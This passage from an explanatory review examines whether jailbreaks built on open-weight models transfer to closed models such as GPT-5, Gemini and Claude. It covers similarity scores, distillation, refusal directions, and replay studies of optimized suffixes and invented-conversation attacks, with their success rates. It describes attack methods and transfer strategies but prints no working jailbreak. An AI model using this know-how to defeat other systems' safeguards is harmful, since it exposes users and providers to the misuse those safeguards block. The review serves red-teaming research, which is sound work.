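The result is 0 if the models share no links and 1 if they share all of them. Here is a small example with five prompts and two neighbors each, for Larch and a second invented open model, Alder:

| Prompt | Nearest two in Larch | Nearest two in Alder | Shared links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bread recipe | cake, shopping list | cake, poem | 1 |
| Cake recipe | bread, shopping list | bread, poem | 1 |
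| Shopping list | cake, bread | poem, letter | 0 |
| Poem | letter, shopping list | shopping list, cake | 1 |
| Letter | poem, shopping list | shopping list, poem | 2 |

Larch groups the shopping list with the recipes, while Alder groups it with the writing tasks. Each model has ten links, and they share five. That makes 15 different links, so the similarity is 5 ÷ 15, or 0.33.

In the real study, each model had a million links. A similarity of 0.5 means two models share two thirds of their links, and Angell and colleagues rarely saw a higher score. Two models that arranged the prompts at random would score about 0.005.

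The prompts were harmless so that the score wouldn't simply reflect which requests each model refuses. Angell and colleagues used the layer four fifths of the way through each model because it predicted transfer best. That choice may make the relationship between the score and transfer look somewhat stronger than it would on new models.

### What similarity predicted

For each pair of models, Angell and colleagues calculated how well an input's strength on the source predicted its success on the target, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen input that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen input that failed on the target. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

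Suppose three inputs succeed on Alder and two fail. The successes have strengths on Larch of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and the failures have strengths of 0.4 and 0.1. The success is stronger on Larch in five of the six possible pairs of a success and a failure, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

Angell and colleagues averaged the AUROCs for the two directions, Larch to Alder and Alder to Larch, because the similarity score is the same in both. They found that the most similar pairs never showed weak transfer. Some dissimilar pairs did, but others transferred well. A high similarity score is therefore a reason to expect Larch's strongest attacks to be among the most effective on Alder, but a low score doesn't show that Alder is safe from them.

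"Transfer" here means that the ranking of attacks carries over. A high AUROC or a high correlation can occur even when the transfer rate is very low.

Attack strength probably also explains why Llama 2 looked so different in Meade and colleagues' experiments. Strings that hardly work on their source model are weak attacks, and Angell and colleagues would not expect weak attacks to transfer even between similar models. The two versions of Llama 2 may well be similar, though Angell and colleagues didn't test them.

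Transfer also depends on the type of attack. The conference version of *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2026) reports that jailbreaks using a persona transferred far more often than those using a cipher.

#### Similarity or family?

In the talk, Angell described the overall relationship as a loose correlation and said that models from the same family tended to be more similar. A developer may train a family on the same data or distill its smaller models from a larger one. It may also give them nearly the same safety training, which could make them fail in the same ways regardless of how their activations are arranged.

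The relationship was much tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. Angell and colleagues take this as a sign that similarity matters more as models grow. But only six of the 20 models were that large, so there were only 15 pairs to compare, and three of the six were 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama. All 20 were text-only, and none used a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network processes each piece of text.

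A listener at the talk proposed a counterexample: the same model just before and just after refusal training. The two versions would arrange harmless prompts almost identically but respond very differently to harmful ones. Angell agreed that someone could construct such a case. The study couldn't have revealed the problem because all 20 models had been through safety training. So a version of Larch with its refusals removed might score as very similar to the original, yet be useless for studying how the original refuses.

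When several models are further trained from the same parent model, the parent's activations seem to help predict which jailbreaks will work on them. *One Leak Away* (2025) built a predictor that used the parent's activations and tested it on descendants that weren't used to train it. For descendants of a Llama 2 chat model, it predicted which jailbreaks would work with an accuracy of about 75 percent or more. That result is less impressive if most of the jailbreaks failed, since always predicting failure would then also be accurate.

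### Making two models more alike

Angell and colleagues tested whether similarity causes transfer by making one open model more similar to another. They used distillation, training the first model (the student) on the second model's (the teacher's) answers to harmless instructions. They also included some of the student's own refusals, because training on harmless answers alone would have weakened its safeguards. The student never saw how the teacher responded to a harmful request.

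Distillation increased similarity in all three pairs of models from different families. The similarity score between Gemma-2 27B and its student, Qwen-2.5 14B, rose from 0.28 to 0.42, so the share of links they had in common rose from about 44 to 59 percent. In the other two pairs, the score rose by 0.10 to 0.12. Distillation within a family had almost no effect, probably because those models were already alike.

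Angell and colleagues then used each student as the source and its teacher as the target. Inputs that were strong on the distilled student worked better on the teacher than inputs that were strong on the original student. This held for all three pairs, whatever threshold they used for "strong". New attacks optimized on the distilled students also transferred better than attacks optimized on the original students. The gains were small for the smaller models and larger for the biggest pair.

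The teacher didn't change, so for the fixed set of 10,329 inputs, the whole improvement must have come from the student becoming better at picking out inputs that work on the teacher. In an example from the talk, one role-play jailbreak was very effective on Qwen-2.5 7B but not on its teacher, Llama-3.1 8B. After distillation, it became much less effective on Qwen too. Before distillation, anyone using Qwen as a proxy for Llama would have gotten a false positive from that jailbreak.

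This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it doesn't show that similarity itself was responsible. Similarity rose early in training and then leveled off, while transfer followed a different course. Angell and colleagues suggest this is because they measured similarity at only one layer, but distillation could also have changed something else that matters more. When a listener asked whether further training of any kind might have made Qwen more resistant, Angell said there wasn't enough evidence to tell. One way to find out would be to distill the student from an unrelated model. If its attacks then transferred to Llama just as well, greater similarity to Llama couldn't be the explanation.

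Meade and colleagues' copy of Llama 2 refused like its teacher but was much easier to attack. A distilled student may therefore respond to existing attacks much as its teacher does and still be a poor predictor of how well the teacher resists new ones.

### When one model attacks another

A tester can also have an open model write attacks on the target and revise each one after seeing the reply. These attacks don't have to transfer, because the open model tailors them to the target. Their success then depends on how capable the two models are. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*.

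Panfilov and colleagues removed the refusals from 22 open models so that the models would agree to act as attackers. They tested these attackers against 29 targets, in more than 600 combinations. Each attacker used up to four existing methods based on human tactics such as role-play and persuasion, with up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests. For each combination, the researchers kept the success rate of the method that worked best.

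They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, and converted each score p with the logit function, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). This spreads out scores near 0 and 1, where a small difference in points can reflect a large difference in ability. The capability gap is the attacker's converted score minus the target's. For a typical target, they found:

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × capability gap − 0.79

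The formula gives an S-shaped curve, on which the success rate falls quickly once the target is more capable than the attacker:

| Attacker's exam score | Target's exam score | Capability gap | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 1.39 | 83% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 31% |
| 50% | 80% | −1.39 | 4% |

An attacker's average success correlated more closely with its exam scores in subjects such as psychology and philosophy than with its scores in science and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that good attackers are persuasive, although the exam doesn't measure persuasion directly.

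The study also included closed models, but only as targets: Google's Gemini, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o-series, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A curve that Panfilov and colleagues fitted only to open Qwen2.5 targets closely matched the success rates on the Gemini and OpenAI models, so in this case a pattern among open models held for closed ones. But every closed target was more capable than every attacker, so the comparison tested only the part of the curve where attacks seldom work. The best open models are now only months behind the best closed ones, so current attackers would probably face much smaller capability gaps.

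Four early Llama models were far harder to attack than their exam scores predicted. Three were versions of Llama 2, which also resisted Meade and colleagues' strings. Panfilov and colleagues think safety training explains this: Llama 2 was known for refusing even some harmless requests, and the fourth model, Llama 3 8B, seems to have been trained on examples of attacks. Later Llama models returned to the general pattern. A developer can therefore make a model much more resistant than its capability suggests, and an outsider could not predict this from the exam score alone.

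### What a tester can measure on a closed target

Calculating similarity requires the activations of both models. Heron's interface returns only text, so a tester can compare Larch with Alder but not with Heron. Averaging Larch's similarity scores across many other open models wouldn't help, since Heron could be unlike all of them. A tester could try distillation by training Larch on Heron's harmless answers, if the provider's terms allowed it, but couldn't check whether the two models had become more alike.

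Strength is easier to measure, because the tester can run each attack many times on Larch alone. But how well strength predicts success depends partly on the similarity, which the tester can't measure. The tester can estimate the capability gap by giving Heron exam questions, but the gap predicts how often tailored attacks will succeed, not whether Heron shares a particular weakness found in Larch.

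Closed systems also differ from the models in these experiments in ways that similarity wouldn't capture. Meade and colleagues drew no firm conclusions from their few tests on closed models, because the developer might already have blocked the strings and they didn't know what filters or hidden instructions surrounded the model. Panfilov and colleagues gave all their targets the same safety instructions to give them a similar baseline, but real products have their own instructions.

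Heron's developer, however, could measure the similarity by downloading Larch and running both models on the same harmless prompts. It could publish the score without releasing Heron's weights. Outside testers could then choose the open model with the highest score as their proxy.

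## Why some attacks carry over and others do not

Attack strength and overall model similarity help predict transfer, but neither shows what an attack exploits in the two models. Researchers have proposed several explanations, the oldest of which comes from work on image classifiers, where attacks transferred between models long before the first chatbot jailbreaks.

### Shared fragile features

An attacker can make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing its pixels so slightly that people see no difference. The altered picture, called an adversarial example, often fools other classifiers too, even ones with a different design and different training pictures. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) argues that this happens because separately trained classifiers learn the same fragile features.

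A feature here is any pattern in the pixels that helps predict the label. Some features, such as the shape of a cat's ears, survive small changes to the picture. Others are faint patterns that people can't make out but that still predict the label, and a tiny change can reverse them. Training rewards only accuracy, so a classifier uses both kinds.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training picture until an existing classifier mistook it for something else, then changed the label to match the mistake. A picture of a dog might now be labeled "cat" and contain faint patterns that the classifier associated with cats. They trained new classifiers on these pictures alone and tested them on ordinary pictures from ten categories. The new classifiers got 63 percent right when the wrong labels were random. They got 44 percent right when each category always received the same wrong label,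 such as "cat" for every dog, even though the visible features then consistently matched the wrong answer. Guessing would have gotten 10 percent right, so the classifiers must have learned something from the faint patterns that helped them classify ordinary pictures.

Ilyas and colleagues also trained classifiers of five designs on the relabeled pictures. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by the first classifier's adversarial examples. Five designs is a small sample, but the theory predicts this result.

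Later work has complicated the theory. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found that the fragile features were of little use to models that learned without labels, for example by filling in missing parts of a picture. These features may therefore be shortcuts that suit one way of training. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that attacks built on classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples transfer better than attacks built on ordinary ones. It argues that this happens because such training shifts a classifier toward meaningful features, which other models also use. If so, an attack transfers only when the models share the feature it targets, but that feature doesn't have to be faint or meaningless.

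### Attacks on inputs and attacks on internals

Adversarial images transfer between classifiers, and text jailbreaks often transfer between language models. But two research groups found that image jailbreaks rarely transfer between vision-language models, which take both images and text. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, suggest that the difference depends on where an attack acts. A data-space attack changes the input, which every model receives in the same form. A representation-space attack changes the numbers inside a model, which each model arranges in its own way.

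Their mathematical argument uses a very simple network. It turns an input x into a list of internal numbers, φ(x), and then adds them up using a list of weights, w, to get its output:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

Suppose Larch and Alder, the two invented open models, are networks of this kind. Larch turns some input into the numbers (2, 7) and outputs the first. Alder stores the same numbers in the opposite order, (7, 2), and outputs the second. Both output 2, and their outputs match on every other input too. If an attacker changes the input so that Larch outputs 5, Alder also outputs 5. But if the attacker adds 3 directly to Larch's first internal number, Larch's output rises to 5. The same change to Alder turns its 7 into 10 and leaves its output at 2.

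More generally, Gupta and colleagues let the second network's internal numbers be a rotated version of the first's. Adding δ to the internal numbers changes the first network's output by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ), where Q is the rotation. If the rotation is random, the δ of a given size that most damages the first network is as likely to help the second as to harm it. The size of its effect on the second network averages about √(2/(πH)) times the size of its effect on the first, where H is how many internal numbers each network has. With 4,096 of them, that is 1.2 percent.

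The proof shows that a representation-space attack can fail to transfer even between two networks that give the same output for every possible input. It doesn't show that a text attack will work on two real models, because real models agree mostly on ordinary inputs and attacks are unusual ones.

Gupta and colleagues then tested the idea by training ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. Attacks on the pixels worked about as well, or slightly less well, on classifiers they weren't made for. Attacks on the internal layers mostly failed to transfer, except occasionally at the first layer, where the classifiers may not yet have diverged much.

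For language models, Gupta and colleagues used soft prompts, which are lists of numbers that are inserted just after a model converts text into numbers and don't correspond to any actual text. Soft prompts that jailbroke one model almost never worked on an unrelated model, but they were erratic even on the model they were made for, which the researchers acknowledge limits their conclusions. Soft prompts did transfer consistently among 13 versions of one small Llama model, most of which the researchers had made by training it further on three different datasets.

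Those 13 versions had nearly the same internal numbers for the same prompts. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated, was above 0.9. For unrelated models it was below 0.05. But a second measure, which ignores rotation, was as high as 0.99 for some unrelated pairs. The score that Angell and colleagues used also ignores rotation, because it depends only on which prompts are neighbors. Two models could therefore score as very similar, and share many text jailbreaks, without sharing any representation-space attacks.

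### Why image jailbreaks rarely transfer

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) is the largest of the studies that prompted this theory, and covered more than 40 open models. Most such models join an existing vision model to an existing language model through a connector, a small network that converts the vision model's output into numbers the language model can use.

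Schaeffer and colleagues used gradients to adjust a picture until a model shown it would answer harmful requests. This always worked on the model under attack but not on other models, even those with the same vision model or language model. Pictures adjusted against eight models at once worked on all eight and no others. Finding them took no longer than finding a picture for a single model.

The researchers then looked for when a picture would transfer. They used Claude 3 Opus to score how harmful and helpful the answers were. Answers from the model the picture was made for scored about 87.5 percent.

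| Target, compared with the attacked model | Result |
|---|---|
| Same starting point, extra training data | Score rose from about 15 percent to between 40 and 60 percent |
| The same model after two more passes through its training data | About 40 percent, against about 30 percent with no attack |
| Same parts, but the connector trained by itself first | No transfer |
| One of nine very similar models, with the picture made to defeat the other eight | Close to the maximum, except when the connector had been trained by itself first |

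The third result points to the connector, because the models had the same parts and differed mainly in how the connector had learned to join them. That fits Gupta and colleagues' theory. Every model can receive the same picture, but each model's own connector converts it into a list of numbers for the language model. Gupta and colleagues found that these numbers were dissimilar in every pair of models they compared. When they skipped the connector and adjusted the numbers directly, the attacks transferred, which locates the obstacle in the connector. However, an attacker could not upload these adjusted numbers as a picture.

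They also tried text jailbreaks on 16 models of the same kind, making each jailbreak to defeat two of them and testing it on the other 14. A single jailbreak could succeed every time on some of the 14 and never on others. Acting on the input evidently makes transfer possible, but whether it happens depends on something else.

Schaeffer and colleagues had suggested a different reason for their result. A nonsense string of 20 tokens has around 10^100 possible forms, while one of their images has around 10^2,000,000. With so many possible images, a search can probably find one that exploits a separate quirk in each of the eight models, without needing a weakness they share. This would explain why eight models were as easy to defeat as one. But attacks on image classifiers also adjust thousands of pixel values, and they do transfer, so the number of possible images can't be the whole reason.

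Neither explanation covers every design. Another group found no transfer between models that process pictures and text together from the start, with no connector. Gupta and colleagues suspect that these models also represent pictures differently from one another, but they didn't test any. Schaeffer and colleagues said only that they had failed to find transferable image jailbreaks, and other researchers have since reported image attacks that work on proprietary models.

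### Refusal directions and nonsense strings

All text jailbreaks act on the input, so the distinction between attacks on inputs and attacks on internals can't explain why some transfer better than others. One study looked for an explanation by examining how nonsense strings affect a model's refusal direction.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) averaged a model's activations over harmful requests and over harmless ones. The refusal direction points from the harmless average to the harmful one. In 13 open chat models, removing the part of the activations along this direction made the models answer harmful requests. Adding to it made them refuse harmless ones, such as a request to list the health benefits of yoga.

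*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* uses this direction to measure three things:

- how far a harmful request by itself lies along the refusal direction
- the push, or how far a string moves the activations back along that direction
- the orthogonal shift, or how far the string moves them in all other directions

Suppose a request puts Larch at 8 along the refusal direction and 2 along an orthogonal direction, and adding a string moves it to 3 and 6. The push along the refusal direction, from 8 to 3, is 5, and the orthogonal shift, from 2 to 6, is 4.

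The researchers generated 100 strings for each of 100 harmful requests on each of four small open models. They then tried every string on the 99 requests it wasn't made for, which gave 990,000 combinations per model. They mostly tested transfer between requests on the same model. They tested transfer between models on one pair, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, with 9,900 combinations in each direction.

The table shows how the odds of success changed when one property rose by one standard deviation and the other two stayed at their averages. (The paper gives these effects as logarithms.)

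| Strings and model | Request further along the refusal direction | Larger push | Larger orthogonal shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | × 0.28 | × 21 | × 1.3 |
| Vicuna | × 0.008 | × 32 | × 0.46 |
| Llama 2 | × 0.25 | × 37 | × 0.76 |
| Llama 3.2 | No clear effect | × 2.9 | × 1.7 |
| Llama 3.2 strings on Qwen 2.5 | × 0.28 | × 3.8 | × 1.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 strings on Llama 3.2 | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |

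The push was the most consistent predictor. A request's similarity to the one the string was made for mattered much less. The last row probably shows no effects because so few of Qwen's strings worked on Llama 3.2.

The refusal direction controls whether a model refuses, so pushing the activations away from it is most of what a jailbreak needs to do. A strong correlation between the size of that push and an attack's success is therefore unsurprising, and it doesn't explain why some strings produce a large push and others don't.

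The researchers also altered the properties to see whether jailbreak success would change. In one experiment, they had a model rephrase each request ten ways. Rephrasings that lay further along the refusal direction were only slightly harder to jailbreak, with correlations of −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2.

In a second experiment, they changed the automated search to favor strings with a larger push. On Llama 3.2, the best of six settings raised the success rate from 1.4 to 2.1 percent, and the two strongest settings lowered it to about 1 percent. Favoring a larger orthogonal shift raised the rate from 1.5 to 2.7 percent at best and cut it to 0.1 percent at worst. Picking the best of six settings somewhat overstates the gain, and the rates of 1.5 and 2.7 percent represent only 29 and 53 successes. Still, four of the six settings for push beat the ordinary search, which suggests that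 the push contributes to success. Both experiments measured success on the model the strings were made for, so neither shows that a larger push helps a string work on a different model.

### Whether the target still recognizes the harm

Lin et al. explain failed transfer in terms of model attention. In their account, a jailbreak works on the source model because the added text draws attention away from the words that reveal a harmful purpose. The search that produces this text fits it so closely to the source model that it diverts the target model's attention much less, so the target detects the harmful purpose and refuses.

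Attention was measured by asking a model to name the intent of a request, then removing one part of the request at a time. The more the prediction changed, the more weight that part had. The main example is a five-word harmful request, with the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 as the source model and the 13-billion-parameter version as the target.

| Share of the weight | Two harmful words | Three neutral words | Added string |
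|---|---|---|---|
| Source, request alone | 58% | 42% | – |
| Source, with string | 15% | 22% | 63% |
| Target, request alone | 58% | 42% | – |
| Target, with string | 26% | 39% | 35% |

The string clearly lost much of its influence on the target. But the target refused even though it gave the harmful words no more weight than the neutral ones, about 13 percent per word. The example therefore doesn't show that renewed focus on the harmful words caused the refusal.

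There is better evidence that the string was closely fitted to the source. When Lin et al. swapped the string's two halves, its weight on the source fell from 63 to 40 percent and the source went back to refusing. An attack that exploited a general weakness probably wouldn't depend so much on word order.

Close fitting doesn't explain all their results, though. Strings made on the smaller Llama 2 got past refusals only 1.4 percent of the time on the larger Llama 2, but 92 percent of the time on Vicuna, which comes from a different developer. Vicuna answers some harmful requests without any string, so the strings may not have caused all of those successes. A tester can check by first sending the requests without the strings.

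### Which explanations compete

Most of these accounts can be true together because they describe different attacks. Gupta and colleagues explain why soft prompts and many image jailbreaks do not transfer between models. The push helps explain which nonsense strings work, and Lin et al. suggest why such strings often fail on another model. Shared features could explain why any attack on the input transfers at all, but the direct evidence comes from image classifiers.

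Researchers disagree about what a successful jailbreak does to the source model. Lin et al. think the model fails to detect the harm. But *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* argues that a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply. It identifies a harmfulness direction distinct from the refusal direction and tests both by asking models whether harmless requests could cause harm. Shifting the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from no to yes, while shifting them along the refusal direction generally left it at no. The second result is weaker evidence than the first, because answering no in that test is also a way of refusing. Some jailbreaks reduced the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal strong. *HARC* (2026) reports that the two directions separate in certain layers, and found the same structure in five model families.

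Whether an attack carries over probably depends on the kind of attack. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) conclude that different kinds of jailbreak work through different internal mechanisms, even on the same model. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts that used 35 methods, and trained small classifiers to predict from an open model's activations whether an attempt would succeed. The classifiers were right at least 70 percent of the time on methods included in their training data, but often did worse than guessing on a method that was left out.

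That is compatible with a single refusal direction if attacks can affect it in different ways. One attack might disguise a request so that the model never starts to refuse, and another might interfere with a refusal that has already begun. Refusal may also be less uniform than Arditi and colleagues thought. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found a different direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, though shifting the activations along any of them had much the same effect on how often the model refused.

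### What success on both models proves

Two models can fail on the same input for different reasons. Suppose a role-play scenario gets both Larch, an open-weight proxy, and Heron, a closed frontier model, to explain how to pick a lock. Larch classifies the request as harmful, but the scenario suppresses its refusal. Heron classifies the scenario as harmless fiction. Larch therefore has face validity as a proxy for Heron but not construct validity. Strengthening refusals might fix Larch but not Heron, which needs to detect harmful requests more reliably.

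Each account sets a different standard for saying that the two models share a weakness:

- If shared features explain transfer, both models must respond to the same pattern in the input. One successful input contains many patterns, so the tester has to vary it and see whether the same changes make it fail on both.
- Under Gupta and colleagues' theory, success with a text attack says little about the models' internals, since two models can behave identically and store everything differently. For the same reason, an attack on internal numbers that fails to transfer doesn't show that the models have different weaknesses.
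- If the push is what matters, the attack should move each model away from its own refusal direction. A tester can confirm this on Larch but not on Heron.
- On Lin et al.'s account, both models must overlook the harmful purpose. An attack that distracts Larch and suppresses refusal in Heron would not count.

The tester can ask Heron, in a separate conversation, whether the role-play request could cause harm. If Heron answers yes but still complies with the request itself, the scenario probably hasn't hidden the harm. This is only indirect evidence, because a direct question may lead Heron to detect a harm that it missed during the role-play. The tester can also ask Larch the same question and compare its answer with its activations to check whether such answers are reliable, at least on the model that the tester can inspect.

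## Replaying attacks from open models on closed ones

The most direct way to test whether a finding about Larch transfers to Heron is to send Heron the same attacks and count how many work. Several research groups have done this with real systems. They develop attacks on open-weight models, where they can search for as long as they like, and then send them unchanged to closed models. Measuring the transfer rate this way doesn't require a theory of why either model fails.

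The newest closed models in the studies below are Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. None of the studies tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the strongest public models of December 2026.

### Optimized strings from 2023 to 2026

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) made this kind of test famous in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They searched for strings that would work on many harmful requests and on three small open models at once. The models were two versions of Vicuna, an early open chatbot, and a similar model called Guanaco. In July 2023 the attacks succeeded up to 84 percent of the time on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66 percent on Google's PaLM 2, and 2 percent on Anthropic's Claude.

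Zou and colleagues thought the GPT models might have done worst against the attacks because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers. PaLM 2 was also easy to attack, though, even without such a link to Vicuna. Training on a closed model's answers may therefore have helped the strings transfer, but they could transfer without it.

Zou and colleagues warned OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing, so those companies have had years to train newer models against such strings. In *TAO-Attack*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested some of the newer models in March 2026. They built one string using one version of Vicuna and replayed it with a full set of harmful requests. It worked on 82 percent of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, but only 8 percent for GPT-4 Turbo, 6 percent for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 4 percent for Gemini 2 Flash. The test included the 25 requests used to build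 the string, which may have raised these rates a little.

Xu and colleagues also reran the 2023 method under the same conditions. It succeeded 30 percent of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo and never on GPT-4 Turbo. Better defenses may explain the fall from 84 percent, but Xu and colleagues also used one source model instead of the original three and had people confirm every success, which could have lowered the rate.

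The choice of source models can make a large difference to how often attacks transfer. *SALSA* (Rajput and Subramanyam, 2026) compares two programs that generate attack strings, giving each 100 tries per request. When the older program had learned only from strings built on Llama 2, it succeeded on 1 percent of requests to GPT-4o. After it also learned from strings built on Vicuna and Guanaco, it succeeded on 22 percent. The new program, which learned from strings built on small Gemma, Qwen and Llama 3.1 models, succeeded on 45 percent of requests to GPT-4o and 99 percent to GPT-3.5 Turbo. The last gain on GPT-4o could come from the new program, but the rise from 1 to 22 percent came from adding source models.

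Those figures, from November 2026, also depend on allowing 100 tries. On Llama 2, which was not one of its sources, the new program succeeded on 96 percent of requests with 100 tries, 48 percent with 15, and 5 percent with one. Rajput and Subramanyam give no such breakdown for GPT-4o. If every try on every request were equally likely to work, a 45 percent success rate after 100 tries would mean about 0.6 percent per try.

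*LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, May 2026) targeted GPT-5, the most recent closed model in these tests of text strings. Six earlier kinds of attack failed every time, as did plain harmful requests. The paper's own attack, which adds short, readable phrases instead of nonsense, succeeded on 18.67 percent of requests with Vicuna as the source model.

The row of zeros is limited evidence about transfer. Some of the six earlier attacks are not replays, because they use the target's replies to revise the next attempt. The closest match to the 2023 method, a string built on open models, worked on 31 percent of requests to GPT-4.1 and none of those to GPT-5. Plain requests to GPT-4.1 succeeded 16 percent of the time, so the string does not account for all of the 31 percent.

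The 18.67 percent is the best result from four settings that Lian and colleagues tried on GPT-5 itself. Two other settings reached 16 and 17 percent, so choosing the best one inflated the result only slightly. The fourth reached less than 2 percent.

Lian and colleagues used GPT-5 through Microsoft's Azure service, where a filter also blocked some attempts. They believe that in many of these cases GPT-5 had begun to comply before the filter stopped its answer. But the error message they reproduce lists the prompt as the cause, which suggests that the filter may have acted on the input. If so, a blocked attempt doesn't show how GPT-5 would have answered.

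| Study and date | Source models | Closed target | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, July 2023 | Vicuna, Guanaco | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Up to 84% |
| | | PaLM 2 | 66% |
| | | Claude | 2% |
| Xu and colleagues, March 2026 | Vicuna | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82% |
| | | GPT-4 Turbo | 8% |
| | | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 6% |
| | | Gemini 2 Flash | 4% |
| Lian and colleagues, May 2026 | Vicuna | GPT-4.1 | 47% |
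| | | GPT-5 | 19% |
| Rajput and Subramanyam, November 2026 (100 tries) | Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 99% |
| | | GPT-4o | 45% |

In each of the 2026 studies, the newer OpenAI model was harder to attack than the older one. Attack success rates from different studies are not comparable because the attacks, requests, judges and numbers of tries all differ. The source models are small or old. Vicuna dates from 2023, and attacks developed on it may have transferred poorly to GPT-5 only because Vicuna is a poor proxy for a model released more than two years later.

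### A conversational attack found on gpt-oss-120b

*ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin et al., 2026) used a much more recent source model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. The attack is an invented conversation in which a harmful request seems like the natural next step. An automated search generated and revised these conversations for 50 requests from a public collection, with up to 100 attempts at each.

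A judge scored every answer from 0 to 5. A 4 means nearly complete instructions that a competent person could carry out with modest extra research, and a 5 means a detailed guide that a novice could follow. The search produced an answer scoring at least 4 for 40 percent of the requests within ten attempts and for 90 percent within 100. The same model's answers to plain requests never scored 4 or higher.

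In May 2026 the researchers took 40 attacks that had scored 5 on gpt-oss-120b and sent them, word for word, to five closed models. The ranges in the table are 95 percent intervals, which show how far the true rate could plausibly be from the rate measured with only 40 attacks.

| Closed model | Scored 4 or 5 | Plausible range | Scored 5 | Scored 0 (refusal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36 of 40 (90%) | 77–96% | 11 | 0 |
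| GPT-5 | 28 of 40 (70%) | 55–82% | 7 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28 of 40 (70%) | 55–82% | 9 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 of 40 (18%) | 9–32% | 3 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 of 40 (15%) | 7–29% | 2 | 25 |

The 70 percent rate on GPT-5 is far higher than any rate the optimized strings achieved there, but the rates have different denominators. Lian and colleagues counted successes among all their requests, while Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues counted them among attacks that had already fully succeeded on the source model. The 28 successes in the second study cover at most 28 of the original 50 requests, or 56 percent, which is still three times the rate for strings. A newer source model may partly explain the difference. Invented conversations may also transfer better because they work through their meaning, which any capable model can follow.

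The transfer rate also falls sharply at the strictest threshold, a score of 5. All 40 attacks reached it on gpt-oss-120b, but only seven (18 percent) did on GPT-5. The 70 percent figure is more useful to a tester who wants to know whether GPT-5 will give substantial help, and the 18 percent figure to one who wants to know whether it will fail as badly as gpt-oss-120b did. The search ran gpt-oss-120b with its randomness turned off, so random variation in its answers probably explains little of the drop.

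The gap between Claude and the other models is also much less certain when only scores of 5 count. The plausible ranges for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are far apart if scores of 4 are included, but without them the comparison is seven attacks against three, which could easily be chance.

Two of the paper's counts are inconsistent. The search fully succeeded on 72 percent of the 50 requests, which would be 36 attacks rather than 40, and the published scores for GPT-5 cover only 39 replies. Neither discrepancy is large enough to change the overall pattern.

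A bigger concern is that gpt-oss-120b was both the source and the judge. The search kept the attacks that the judge scored highly. If gpt-oss-120b tends to overrate a certain kind of answer, such as confident technical text that wouldn't work in practice, the search would favor attacks that produce it, and the judge would then overrate similar answers from GPT-5 and Gemini. This could inflate the 70 percent figures, but it can't easily explain why Claude did so much better, because most of Claude's replies were outright refusals, which are easy for any judge to recognize. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues left checks by people and by other judges to future work.

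The researchers did not adapt any conversation to Claude, so its low rates are not evidence that it resists this class of attack. Even the 70 percent rates may be below what a determined attacker could achieve. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues cite a different attack, optimized directly on each target, that succeeded at least 90 percent of the time on GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

The attack's success also depends on how it reaches the model. The invented conversation includes replies that the assistant never gave. Programmers can often submit such a history through a provider's API, but someone typing into an ordinary chatbot can't. When the researchers sent the same text to gpt-oss-120b as a single message, the share of requests scoring at least 4 fell from 90 to 72 percent, and the share scoring 5 from 74 to 38 percent. They replayed only the full conversation on the closed models, so the rates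 for ordinary chatbot users could be considerably lower.

### Would other open models have predicted these results?

Before turning to closed models, Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues ran the same search on three other open models. They then took successful attacks from each of the four models and replayed them on the other three. The table shows how many of the replayed attacks scored at least 4.

| Source | On Qwen3-8B | On gpt-oss-20b | On Llama 3.1 70B | On gpt-oss-120b |
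|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | – | 16% | 64% | 2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82% | – | 70% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92% | 8% | – | 6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 70% | 72% | 46% | – |

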